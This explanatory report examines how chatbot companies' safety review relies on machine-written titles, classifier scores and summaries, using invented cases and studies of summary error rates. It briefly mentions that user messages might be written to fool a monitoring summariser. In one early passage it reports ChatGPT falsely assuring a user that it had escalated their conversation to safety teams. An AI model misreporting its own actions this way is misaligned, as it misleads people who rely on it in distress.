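# Machine-made conversation summaries, titles and labels as evidence in safety review

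## What safety reviewers read instead of the conversation

In safety review, a company that runs a chatbot decides whether a conversation breaks its rules or signals danger, and what to do about it. The outcome may be no action, a warning, a ban or a call to the police. No company can have people read everything its users write. OpenAI says more than 900 million people use its chatbot, ChatGPT, each week, according to eWEEK's *Florida AG’s OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims*. Software therefore screens the conversations first, and people look mainly at what it flags.

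Safety reviewers may read the transcript of a conversation or a derived record, which is anything a machine produces from a transcript. The transcript is the full, time-stamped record of what the user and the model wrote, and anyone using another record must check it against the transcript. One kind of derived record is the title, the few words that name a chat in the user's list. A model usually writes the title, and the user can change it. Another kind comes from a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as "violence" or "self-harm". The classifier's output includes a label, which is the category, and a score, which measures how strongly the text matched it. A third kind is the summary, which retells the conversation in fewer words. A derived record has a provenance if someone kept a note of what produced it, from which text, when, and with which model and instructions.

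### One conversation, from flag to referral

In an invented case, a man spends three weeks complaining to ChatGPT about a former manager. He mentions that his brother owns a rifle and asks what time the office car park empties. Late one night he writes that the manager will not live to see Christmas, and the next morning he takes it back.

OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes what would happen next. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in writing before answering), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. A flag occurs when a label or score passes a set threshold and triggers review or action. The threat would probably be flagged and the question about the car park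 probably would not, though OpenAI notes that a message can look harmless until a longer pattern gives it another meaning.

Flags largely determine which conversations a person opens. OpenAI has stated that in its work against child sexual abuse, expert human review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". Reports from users and outsiders can also lead to review, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, but they depend on somebody having seen the content. Software finds only what its operators have set it to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company's investigators were at one time looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not yet begun to search conversations for self-harm or psychological distress.

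A chatbot's promise to report a conversation does not flag it for review. ChatGPT assured a user named Brooks that it had escalated their conversation to OpenAI's safety teams, but it has no way to do so. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that the company confirmed this to the former researcher whose analysis the article describes.

After the flag, OpenAI says, trained staff assess the content, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The company says it employs them because automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". In the invented case, the nuance is the retraction, and perhaps the fact that the rifle belongs to someone else.

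It is a little unclear whether staff review every flag. The April post says staff assess whatever the software flags, but the moderation page, which OpenAI updated six days later, says staff "may review flagged content". If "may" is accurate, some flags lead to action, or to nothing, without a person reviewing them.

A reviewer can dismiss the case, lower its priority, find a violation, or escalate it to a more thorough or more senior review. OpenAI escalates a limited subset of cases to an in-depth investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk using "structured criteria" that the post does not list. When an offence warrants a ban, the company aims to revoke access at once and may also close the user's other accounts. A banned user can appeal. OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", but according to the moderation page, it can also reverse the outcome.

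The last step is referral, in which a company reports a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI's test is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which a user can meet without specifying a target, means and time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

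Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, appears to work in much the same order. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) relays press accounts of a Florida arrest report, according to which automated monitoring flagged a user's messages about shooting up a sheriff's office, a human team read them, and the company went to the police. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do but not who does it, how fast, or at what threshold.

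### What may be on the reviewer's screen

OpenAI's post names the stages but doesn't describe what reviewers see on screen. The phrase "assesses the conversation in context" could describe a reviewer scrolling through three weeks of messages or one reading a paragraph of machine-written summary with the worst line in bold. The table shows where a derived record could be used at each stage and what the company's account doesn't specify.

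| Stage | Derived record that could enter | What OpenAI's account leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Labels and scores on single messages or whole accounts | The thresholds |
| Human review | A title in a list of chats, a label and score beside the case, a summary above the text | What the reviewer sees first, and how much of the transcript the reviewer must read |
| In-depth investigation | A summary covering many conversations | Whether the investigator goes back to the transcript |
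| Ban | A label, as the reason for the ban | How specific a reason the user gets |
| Appeal | The original label or summary | Whether a new reviewer reads the transcript afresh |
| Referral | A summary or an extract for the police | What the police receive |

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (16 November 2026) announced a tool for detecting abusive images. The tool gives each unfamiliar image a score "to guide human reviewers", according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), so in this case, at least, the person who decides receives a score. The score is for an image rather than a conversation, though, and the reviewers work at partner companies.

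Machine-written accounts of conversations also exist inside OpenAI. The company has tested what it calls safety summaries, which give ChatGPT context for its replies in sensitive conversations, as OpenAI has described. Separately, OpenAI has had AI judges go through millions of conversations for faults in the model's behaviour and write diagnoses that quote the evidence. These records serve other ends than deciding about a user. They do show that the company can produce summaries and reasoned verdicts in bulk, and a team that Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* calls "tiny" would have an obvious use for them. Whether it has them is not public. (Some people read ChatGPT conversations for a different purpose altogether: Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that humans read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's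 models. That is not safety review.)

More is known about what reaches police, because criminal cases produce documents. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes one case from the police affidavit. In May 2026 the FBI told police in Palm Beach County, Florida, that OpenAI had contacted it about a user, Darren Zhou, who had repeatedly described plans to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. Zhou later pleaded guilty. The deputy who reviewed the logs saw a pattern of rehearsal and planning in them. But the logs held only Zhou's messages, not ChatGPT's replies, according to a Palm Beach Post report that The Daily Wire quotes. In Brazil, a lawyer for a man whom police arrested after an OpenAI referral similarly complains that investigators got the client's queries without the answers, Rijo reports. The man, who denies guilt through the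 lawyer, spent 54 days in custody.

A log with one side missing is incomplete evidence, because the meaning of a message can depend on what it answers. "Yes, tonight" could answer a question about dinner or one about a gun. The replies also show what the model did. Press reports on the accused gunman in a shooting at Florida State University list the suspect's questions to ChatGPT without its full answers, and eWEEK observes that this makes it harder to tell whether the chatbot gave operational help. Experts in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026), an article on the Brazilian case, stress the need to analyse the complete context of such conversations. For Zhou, the missing half may have changed little because there were also threatening texts to the victim, but a case that rests on the chat alone lacks that support.

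### Faithfulness and coverage

A summary can go wrong by including something false or by leaving out something that matters, and each failing needs its own measure.

Faithfulness is the share of statements in a summary that the transcript supports. If a summary of the invented conversation makes 20 statements and the transcript supports 19 of them, its faithfulness is 19 ÷ 20, or 95%.

Coverage is the share of the transcript's decision-relevant facts that appear in the summary. Suppose eight facts matter in deciding whether to call the police: the manager is a real person, the man knows the workplace, he asked about the car park, he made a threat, he gave a rough date, a relative has a rifle, he withdrew the threat, and ChatGPT refused to help. If the summary contains six of them, its coverage is 75%.

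Faithfulness and coverage can vary independently. A summary that says only "The user threatened a former manager" is 100% faithful but covers one fact in eight, or 12.5%. Coverage also takes more work to measure. A reviewer can check faithfulness by looking for each of the summary's statements in the transcript, but checking coverage requires reading the whole transcript first and deciding which facts are decisive. Two careful people may draw up different lists.

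Neither percentage reflects how serious the errors are. Suppose the one unsupported statement is that the man himself owns a rifle, and the two missing facts are the retraction and the refusal. The summary would then make the man seem more dangerous in three ways, even though 95% and 75% look respectable. The faithfulness figure would be the same if the unsupported statement were about the day of the week.

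OpenAI's figures for its safety summaries roughly correspond to these measures. OpenAI reports that across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality and 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance. The factuality score is an average rating and doesn't mean the summaries were 87% faithful. Many summaries with small errors could produce the same average as a few that were badly wrong. The relevance score corresponds even less closely to coverage, because a summary may contain only relevant facts and still omit the one that would have changed the decision.

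### Pointer, substitute, proof of knowledge

How much any of these errors matters depends on what someone does with the record.

A derived record is a pointer when it leads a person to open the transcript and decide from that. The review in OpenAI's April post works this way, at least as described. False pointers waste reviewers' time. Technopolis News reports that in early tests with partners, OpenAI's image classifier flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, so a reviewer who once had 1,000 images to open would have 520. A missing pointer is a more serious mistake, because nobody opens the conversation or learns that it was missed.

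When a person or system acts on the record without opening the transcript, the record is a substitute. Every error in it then affects the decision, so both faithfulness and coverage become critical. According to Technopolis News, ChatGPT's warning screens for users who seek sexualised material about children also suspend the account for 24 hours, which suggests that detection alone may be enough to trigger a suspension. Parents also have to rely on a substitute. OpenAI may notify them when its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager, but they cannot see the conversation and receive "only" the information they need to support the child. There are good privacy reasons for this, but it leaves parents fully dependent on the notice, whether a person or a machine writes it.

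A summary meant to point reviewers to the transcript can end up replacing it, even if nobody decides that it should. A reviewer with a long queue may open the transcript, find the line the summary mentioned, and close it without reading the rest. The case file will still show that a human looked at the conversation. In the invented case, that reviewer would have found the threat but missed the retraction made the next morning.

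Lawyers and regulators also use these records, mostly after harm has occurred, to establish what a company knew and when. Conversation titles are used this way in the lawsuit *Doe v. OpenAI*. Waldvogel and De Vynck report that after the mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had earlier banned the alleged killer's account for breaking its rules but had not told the police. They also report that victims' families have sued, alleging inadequate safeguards. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police to the account, which the company had banned in June. The ban is good evidence that the company had found a violation, but it does not establish how much of the conversation anyone had read.

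A flag is weaker evidence than a ban of what a company knew. Daily Citizen's *Florida Expands Criminal Investigation into ChatGPT*, from an advocacy group's site, lists what OpenAI "knew" before 16-year-old Adam Raine's death by suicide in April 2025, including some 370 messages flagged for self-harm. If the count is right and the flags date from that time, OpenAI's systems held the information. But "knew" also suggests that employees had it, which the flags alone don't show. It matters when and how the flags were made, because a score computed later by running old messages through a classifier is no evidence of what the company had in front of it at the time.

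An inaccurate record can still prove knowledge. A summary that wrongly says a man has a rifle is no evidence that he owned one, but if a reviewer read it on a Tuesday and closed the case, it is strong evidence that the company had been told by then that he was armed.

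## How titles, labels and summaries are made, and what each step loses

A title, label or summary can only reflect the part of the transcript used to make it. Titles are often made from a single message. A classifier may process each message without the ones around it. A summary can draw on the whole conversation but has to fit it into a few paragraphs. Software that summarises summaries may not use the transcript at all.

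### Titles

It is easiest to see how titles are made in open-source chat software, because its makers publish their settings. LibreChat, for example, is a program that organisations can run themselves to chat with models from several companies. According to LibreChat's *Shared Endpoint Settings*, the program requests a title as soon as the user sends the first message, while the chat model is still writing its reply. The request contains that message and an instruction to write a title in "5 words or less, no punctuation or quotation". The title usually appears within a second or two. An administrator can make LibreChat wait for the full reply, use a cheaper model for titles, rewrite the instructions or turn titles off.

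The default instructions ban punctuation, so a title that follows them has no question mark or quotation marks from which a reviewer could tell that the user was asking something or repeating someone else's words.

Open WebUI, a similar program, also writes titles through a separate background request. Open WebUI's *Task Models* recommends using a small, fast model for this. If the model's answer is not in the expected format, the program uses the user's entire first message as the title. In chats with agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), it uses the first 50 characters of that message when no suitable model is available. A title may therefore be in the user's words or a model's, and readers can't always tell which from the title alone. The background requests also skip any filter that an administrator has installed to log messages, so a log made that way can contain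 the whole conversation without showing where its title came from.

Microsoft 365 Copilot used the first prompt as a chat's title until March 2025, according to Microsoft's *Chat sessions will have titles generated by large language models (LLM)* (2025). After that, a language model wrote the title once Copilot had replied to the first prompt. Microsoft left the older titles as they were, so a user's list may contain both kinds.

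Titling conversations from their opening message seems to be common. LlamaIndex's *Generate Session Title* documents this method for a toolkit for building AI applications, and a reply in the Google forum thread *"Untitled prompt" issue* describes it for Gemini, Google's chatbot.

It is harder to tell whether the software later changes the title. For ChatGPT, users' posts on OpenAI's forum conflict. *Dynamic or Retrospective Chat Title Updates* describes titles that come from the first message and no longer fit once the conversation has moved on. In *Dynamic chat renaming makes ChatGPT Projects unreliable for serious long-term professional work*, whose example titles date from August 2026, a user complains that ChatGPT may replace even titles that the user chose by hand. Replies on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat, also conflict. *Cursor Renaming Threads* says that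 automatic naming runs only on the first message, while *The issue is with the naming of the chat window* says that Cursor can rename a chat when its topic changes a lot. Forum posts are weak evidence of how a product works today, but they are reason enough for a reviewer to find out when the software wrote a title before assuming that it describes the start or end of a conversation.

The user may also have written it. ChatGPT has a Rename option in each chat's menu, as TechRadar's *Pinned chats in ChatGPT are here* explains, and Claude has one too, according to Anthropic's *Delete or rename a conversation*. For business customers on its Enterprise plan, Anthropic keeps a log in which renaming a conversation is a separate event. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* lists a field for the new name but none for the old one, so the entry could show that a title had changed without showing what the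 machine had originally written. (The same page states that exported logs leave out chat titles, which is hard to square with that field.)

### Labels and scores

A classifier replaces the text with numbers. In a common design, developers train a neural network on texts that people or other models have already sorted into categories. Given a new text, the network calculates a raw number *z* for each category, and a standard formula converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

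score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw number of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a raw number of 2 gives about 0.88. The software attaches the label when the score is high enough.

The score doesn't include the reason for it. A sincere threat and a line from a gangster film could both get 0.88 for violence, and someone who had only the number couldn't tell them apart. If the classifier receives one message at a time, the score also can't reflect that the user explained 30 turns earlier that this was a screenplay.

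Harm that lies in the pattern of use also becomes hard to find when a classifier reduces each interaction to a single value, as Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025). For example, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. It is hard to tell which from a single click.

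A language model can also do a classifier's job if its instructions define the categories and ask for a rating. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used such ratings to look for mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5, where 5 meant most likely to show concerning behaviour. They grouped the conversations by subject and compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match.

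The groups that didn't match are more informative. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with a résumé, perhaps because résumés, like attempts to track someone, are full of personal details. They also flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures and programming questions that touched on security. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

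These results are from 2024, and the paper treated the model's ratings as correct. They show where two automated methods disagreed, but only suggest which one was probably wrong. Group averages also don't show how often the methods agreed on individual conversations, which is what matters to a user whose account is under review.

### Summaries under a length limit

To write a summary, a language model is given the transcript and instructions, and generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is a plausible continuation of everything before it. The procedure doesn't include checking finished sentences against the transcript, so a plausible sentence with no basis in the conversation can stay in the summary unless someone adds a check.

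When a text is too long, the software may cut it before the model starts writing. Open WebUI lets prompt writers pass on only the beginning of a text, only the end, or half the allowed length from each, with three dots replacing the middle. They can also pass on only the first five messages. In the case of the man and his former manager, a summary of the first five messages would probably contain no threat, and a summary of everything up to midnight on the last day would contain the threat without the retraction.

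An instruction such as "in 100 words" makes the model choose what to include, while a hard cap on output tokens stops it when it reaches the limit, sometimes in mid-sentence. Open WebUI warns that titles can be cut off when a reasoning model uses up its 1,000-token limit before reaching the answer.

What a summary keeps depends largely on the instructions given to the model. In Anthropic's system for monitoring computer use, in which Claude operates a computer for the user, an interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, while its summary is only a few hundred. Sumers and colleagues instructed the model to include the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. They don't publish the exact instructions, because a user who knew them could write messages designed to fool the summariser.

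A reviewer can look up a conversation's outcome and language in the transcript, but usually not the user's intent. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their system "cannot definitively determine user intentions behind a request". Yet if a summary has a field for intent, it will generally be filled in, and the guess will be worded as confidently as the facts beside it.

### Seven kinds of distortion

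The table gives an invented example of each way in which a summary can depart from what people wrote.

| Distortion | Transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | User: "My brother owns a rifle." | The user has bought ammunition. |
| Omission | User, at night: "I'll make him pay." Next morning: "I didn't mean that." | The user threatened to make a man pay. |
| Wrong speaker | Model: "Are you thinking about revenge?" User: "I just want to sleep." | The user is thinking about revenge. |
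| Lost hedge | User: "I might drive over there, I don't know." | The user plans to drive there. |
| Lost frame (fiction, quotation or joke) | User: "In chapter three she robs the bank. How does she get away?" | The user asks how to escape after a bank robbery. |
| Lost order in time | User: "I bought the knife for a camping trip in 2019. She left me last week." | After a break-up, the user mentioned having bought a knife. |
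| Stronger wording | User: "I'm furious with her." | The user expressed violent hostility towards a woman. |

Tamkin and colleagues list some of the causes among their system's limits: the model may invent things, misinterpret slang or other phrases that depend on context, or miss sarcasm.

Some of these distortions are easier to catch than others. A reviewer who searches the transcript for "ammunition" will find nothing and become suspicious. A search for "revenge" will find the word in the model's question, and a hurried reviewer may take that as confirmation. The knife sentence is even harder to catch because every part of it is true. The user did mention the knife after the break-up, and the purchase looks like preparation only because the summary omits its date. A reviewer could mark the sentence as supported, and the summary's faithfulness score would stay at 100%.

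Stronger wording may come partly from the instructions. If they define categories of harm in the language of a company's rules, the model can replace a word like "furious" with a similar but stronger phrase from those rules, such as "violent hostility".

### Two invented conversations

A user asks for help with the plot of a crime novel, and the software titles the chat "Crime novel plot help". The title fits the first 36 of the chat's 40 messages. In message 37, the user gives a street address, mentions that a former girlfriend really lives there, and asks how the burglar in the story would get in without waking her.

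If the software wrote the title from the first message, as LibreChat does by default, the other 39 messages had no effect on it. A classifier that receives only message 37 might give it a low score because it contains no threat. A 100-word summary that gave every message equal space would have two and a half words for message 37. A model told to state the topic would reasonably write that the user worked on a novel about a burglary, which is true but omits the address, the only fact a safety reviewer needs. A model told to list any real people and places would be more likely to include the address.

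The user may still be innocent, because novelists do use real houses in their fiction. But a reviewer can't weigh that possibility without knowing that the conversation contains the address.

In another invented chat, the title makes a harmless conversation look dangerous. The user writes: "How much insulin is a lethal dose? I'm a nurse and we have a patient who has overdosed. What do we do first?" The model explains how to treat the patient. The software titles the chat "Lethal insulin dose".

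All three words of the title are in the message, but the title leaves out the nurse, the patient and the request for treatment, so it could also describe a poisoner's chat. A cruder method, using the first 50 characters of the message, would have done better here. Open WebUI falls back on this method in some agent chats. It would have produced "How much insulin is a lethal dose? I'm a nurse and", which breaks off mid-sentence but keeps the most important word, "nurse".

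A person or model with access to the whole conversation could write a summary that restores what the title left out. If the software summarizes the user's activity from titles alone, it can't recover the detail about the nurse, and the next summary may describe "an interest in lethal doses".

### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic built Clio, which it described in December 2024, to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. For each conversation, a model answers a question, such as what the topic is, and leaves out private information. Software turns the answers into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, then groups the answers whose numbers are close. A model examines sample conversations from each group and writes a title and summary for the group. Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, where "Assistance writing a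 dark comedy" might come under "Writing assistance". A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

The model writes a group's title from a sample of its conversations, so a person's conversation can be given a title based entirely on other people's. Tamkin and colleagues warn that a title may be too broad or may not fit every conversation in the group.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects were known in advance, Clio reconstructed the distribution of subjects with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that an analyst can use Clio to learn what people talk about, but not that it captures the details of any one conversation. The crime novel chat would count as a success if Clio grouped it under writing, even though the chat included an address.

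Clio's privacy rules also work against the needs of a safety reviewer. In ordinary use, it discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model then removes any group whose summary still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper about extracting private information from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. It describes the final check as a rating from 1, for summaries with names or locations, to 5, for those with only general details. The novelist's reviewer would be looking for names and locations.

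For safety work, Anthropic dropped the minimum size and the final check, and let a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. It did not list the instruction to leave private details out of each conversation's summary as dropped. Used this way, Clio revealed things that no single transcript would have. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them.

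Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's output as leads that need further checking before they can support a decision, and Anthropic took no automated action against users solely because of a Clio group. Clio also can't establish that a kind of misuse is absent. Because it looks for patterns across many conversations, it isn't useful for finding a single extreme case, which is usually what matters when reviewing for threats of violence.

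The method that Sumers and colleagues described two months later focuses more on individual users. A model first summarises each interaction. The summaries are short enough that hundreds fit into one further request. From them, the model writes a report, usually on a single user, that breaks down what the user was doing and analyses possible harm. The instructions define levels of harm with examples, and the level the model assigns determines whether a person looks at the case. The model must also flag overtly harmful use that the instructions don't list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives this way.

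Anthropic's staff checked summaries of single interactions against the originals. They graded each summary "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" for accuracy, meaning it had no invented content, and for completeness. They gave 96% of the summaries "Mostly" or better for accuracy and 98% for completeness.

Accuracy and completeness here are similar to faithfulness and coverage, but the staff graded whole summaries instead of counting statements or facts, and "mostly" allows minor faults. The material was also computer use, where a typical record is a series of clicks and web pages. Such records presumably contain less sarcasm and fewer retractions than three weeks of complaints about a manager. The summariser was a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced. The figures are encouraging for the task Anthropic tested, but they may not hold for other tasks.

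The reports on whole users were harder to check. Reviewers read each report and, if they agreed that it pointed to a violation, opened the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Anthropic then used their judgements to measure and improve the harm ratings. This is a sensible way to catch false alarms, but it is less likely to catch omissions, because they give reviewers no reason to open the interactions.

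Layered summaries have since reached ordinary chat software. LibreChat can put a one-line heading over each block of an agent's work and a further summary over each phase containing at least two blocks. An administrator can limit how much of each tool's input and output the model receives when writing these, for example to 600 characters. The headings help users skim, but a heading might be based on only the first few lines of a long file, which matters in a dispute over what the agent did.

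### What repetition does to a fact

Suppose that a fact has a 0.9 chance of surviving each level of summarising. Its chance of surviving two levels is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A decision usually needs several facts at once. To see that the insulin question is harmless, a reviewer needs to know that the user is a nurse, that there is a patient, that the overdose has already happened, and that the nurse wants to treat it. If the losses are independent, the chance that all four facts survive one level is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. In general, for *n* facts and *k* levels, each with the same chance *p*, it is

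p^(n × k)

which for four facts and two levels gives 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. For all four to get through two levels 95% of the time, each would need a chance of about 0.994 at each level.

Treating the losses as independent is a simplification, because the nurse mentioned most of these facts in one sentence and a summariser might well keep or drop them together. If it always kept all four or none, the chance of all four surviving one level would be 0.9 instead of 0.66. However the losses are connected, that chance can't be lower than 0.6, because with a 0.1 risk for each fact, the chance of losing at least one is at most 0.4.

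A constant 0.9 is probably too high for the upper level. A report on 300 interactions has very little room for any one of them, so it may omit a detail that took up a line in the summary of a single interaction. The citations in Anthropic's reports can help, because a reviewer can follow them to the original interactions and find facts the report left out. But the model selects what to cite. If it doesn't cite the one interaction that matters, a reviewer who also opens ten of the 300 at random has a one in 30 chance of finding it.

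## How often machine summaries of conversations are wrong

The 0.9 in that calculation was an assumption. Researchers have measured error rates, mostly in notes of medical consultations, and their results range from about 1% to 70%. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted. For example, a summariser that gets one sentence in 70 wrong is about 99% accurate by sentence, but if each summary is 30 sentences long, about 35% of its summaries will probably contain an error.

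### OpenAI's safety summaries

A model trained for safety reasoning writes OpenAI's safety summaries, which cover earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Mental health experts advised on when the model should write a summary and how much earlier context might matter. OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time.

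The summaries' average of 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, mentioned earlier, fits very different sets of scores. If the evaluators gave only fours and fives, then 34% of the scores were fives and 66% were fours:

0.34 × 5 + 0.66 × 4 = 4.34

If they gave only fives and ones, then 83.5% were fives and 16.5% were ones:

0.835 × 5 + 0.165 × 1 = 4.34

In the first case, the summaries have only minor faults, if any. In the second, one in six has the worst possible accuracy rating, which would be at least 660 of OpenAI's more than 4,000 evaluations.

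The average limits how many scores can be low. On a scale from 1 to 5, a score of 1 is four points below the maximum, and the average is 0.66 below it, so at most 0.66 ÷ 4, or 16.5%, of the scores can be 1. By the same reasoning, at most 22% can be 2 or lower, and at most 33% can be 3 or lower. The real shares could be anywhere between zero and those limits.

OpenAI doesn't explain what separates a 4 from a 3, whether the scale starts at 0 or 1, or who gave the scores. If another model gave them, they may be too high. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025), which compared automatic measures of faithfulness with human judgements, attributes one of its results to language models' general tendency to overestimate faithfulness.

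An older hospital study is more informative because it published the full spread of ratings. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, from December 2024, looked at the notes that emergency doctors write when they pass a patient to a ward. Machine-written notes averaged 4.52 out of 5 for correctness. Of the 150 correctness ratings, 98 were fives, 39 were fours, 13 were threes and none were lower. Usefulness averaged 4.04, and 12 of the usefulness ratings were twos.

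OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT replied more safely when the signs of risk were spread over several conversations. After its updates, which combined the summaries with new training, GPT-5.5 Instant's performance improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. So imperfect summaries can apparently help a chatbot reply with more care. A wrong summary may make ChatGPT needlessly cautious with somebody for a while, but the same mistake in a referral could send the police to that person's home. OpenAI's scores therefore can't show that the summaries are accurate enough for referrals.

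### Chats with an AI assistant

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries of ordinary conversations between a person and an AI assistant, which are the best match for a safety reviewer's material. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, summarise 192 conversations, each 4 to 20 turns long. They told the model to be faithful and concise and to include all necessary details. Two annotators checked every summary for ten kinds of error, and the researchers settled disagreements.

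In 70.3% of the summaries, the annotators found at least one error that the researchers class as hallucination. These errors range from swapping the order of two turns to adding a reason that nobody gave. Most kinds of error appeared in roughly 15% to 30% of the summaries, and each usually affected a single sentence. Most of the summaries therefore contained a sentence that a careful reader of the chat would have corrected, but 70.3% is not the share that described something that never happened.

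The summaries also left out at least one whole turn in 29.7% of cases, most often from the middle of the conversation. The share rises to 73.4% if any missing detail counts, a test that the researchers call unrealistic. A missing turn hardly matters in a chat about steak recipes, but in the case of the man and his former manager, it could be the retraction.

Another error, which is easy to overlook, is stating as fact something that a speaker only said. The model did this in 20.8% of the summaries. For example, changing "The user said that he owns a rifle" to "The user owns a rifle" leaves out that the only evidence is the user's word, and users boast, lie and invent stories. Ramnath and colleagues don't count this as hallucination, because it does no harm in casual use, but they do consider it a problem when the stakes are high, such as in a conversation between a bank's agent and a client.

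In the same study, language models did only moderately well at finding the errors that the annotators had marked. This is another reason to want to know who scored OpenAI's summaries.

The chats in this study were short and mostly harmless, while the ones that worry a safety reviewer may run for weeks. Newer models also now outperform Llama 3.3. The first difference probably raises the error rate in safety review and the second probably lowers it, but the study doesn't show which effect is larger.

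### Medical notes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. Researchers have tested them often. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, in which reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 studies analysed the risk to patients.

The figure of 1.47% comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025). They had GPT-4 write 450 notes in 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts, and varied the instructions and steps across experiments. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript with the note. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

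Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.5%) had no support in the transcript, and 84 of those errors were major. The notes averaged 29 sentences each, so if the errors were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one error and about 17% would contain a major one. These shares would be lower if the errors clustered in a few notes.

The omission rate of 3.45% also understates the share of relevant facts missing from the notes, because it divides by all 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, relevant or not. The doctors marked 1,712 of those sentences as relevant but missing from the notes. On average, the model left out 3.8 relevant sentences per note, and 0.6 of those omissions were major.

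In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list. Over 25 notes, this version produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 for a version that worked directly from the transcript. The two versions also differed in other ways, but the result is a reason for caution about summarising summaries.

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, came closer to measuring coverage. They used recordings of 14 simulated appointments, for which two experts had listed the key facts. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they played the recordings to five digital scribes. The four commercial scribes got 77% to 83% of the key facts right, and a free one got 54%. About three quarters of the errors were omissions.

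The scribes also failed on different facts. All five got the same 35.8% of the facts right and the same 4.3% wrong, so for most facts, whether the reader learned of them depended on the product. The most dangerous error in the study came from the free scribe. A doctor had decided to admit a patient with sepsis at once and start antibiotics. According to the scribe's note, the doctor would consider admission and would give antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

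Omissions are more common than hallucinations, but a hallucination is more likely to be serious. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial scribes on eight consultations played by actors, and every scribe made errors. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors. Doctors rated 18.8% of the hallucinations as severe, but only 5.3% of the omissions. Omissions still accounted for 60% of all severe errors because there were so many more of them. A safety reviewer who only checks each statement in a summary against the transcript would find the hallucinations but miss the omissions.

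The number of errors depended heavily on the kind of conversation. Summaries of a headache consultation with a clear diagnosis had a median of 0 errors, while summaries of a rash consultation with an uncertain diagnosis and more tests to come had a median of 5. Draper and colleagues suspect that the software has difficulty with uncertainty and ambiguous answers, such as "no, no, no, no, yes". They also found that an 11-minute consultation got a summary about as long as a 5-minute one did, and they warn doctors to check for missing psychosocial details. Three weeks of complaints about a manager resemble the rash consultation more than the headache one, because they are long and ambivalent, contain no clear diagnosis, and consist mostly of psychosocial details.

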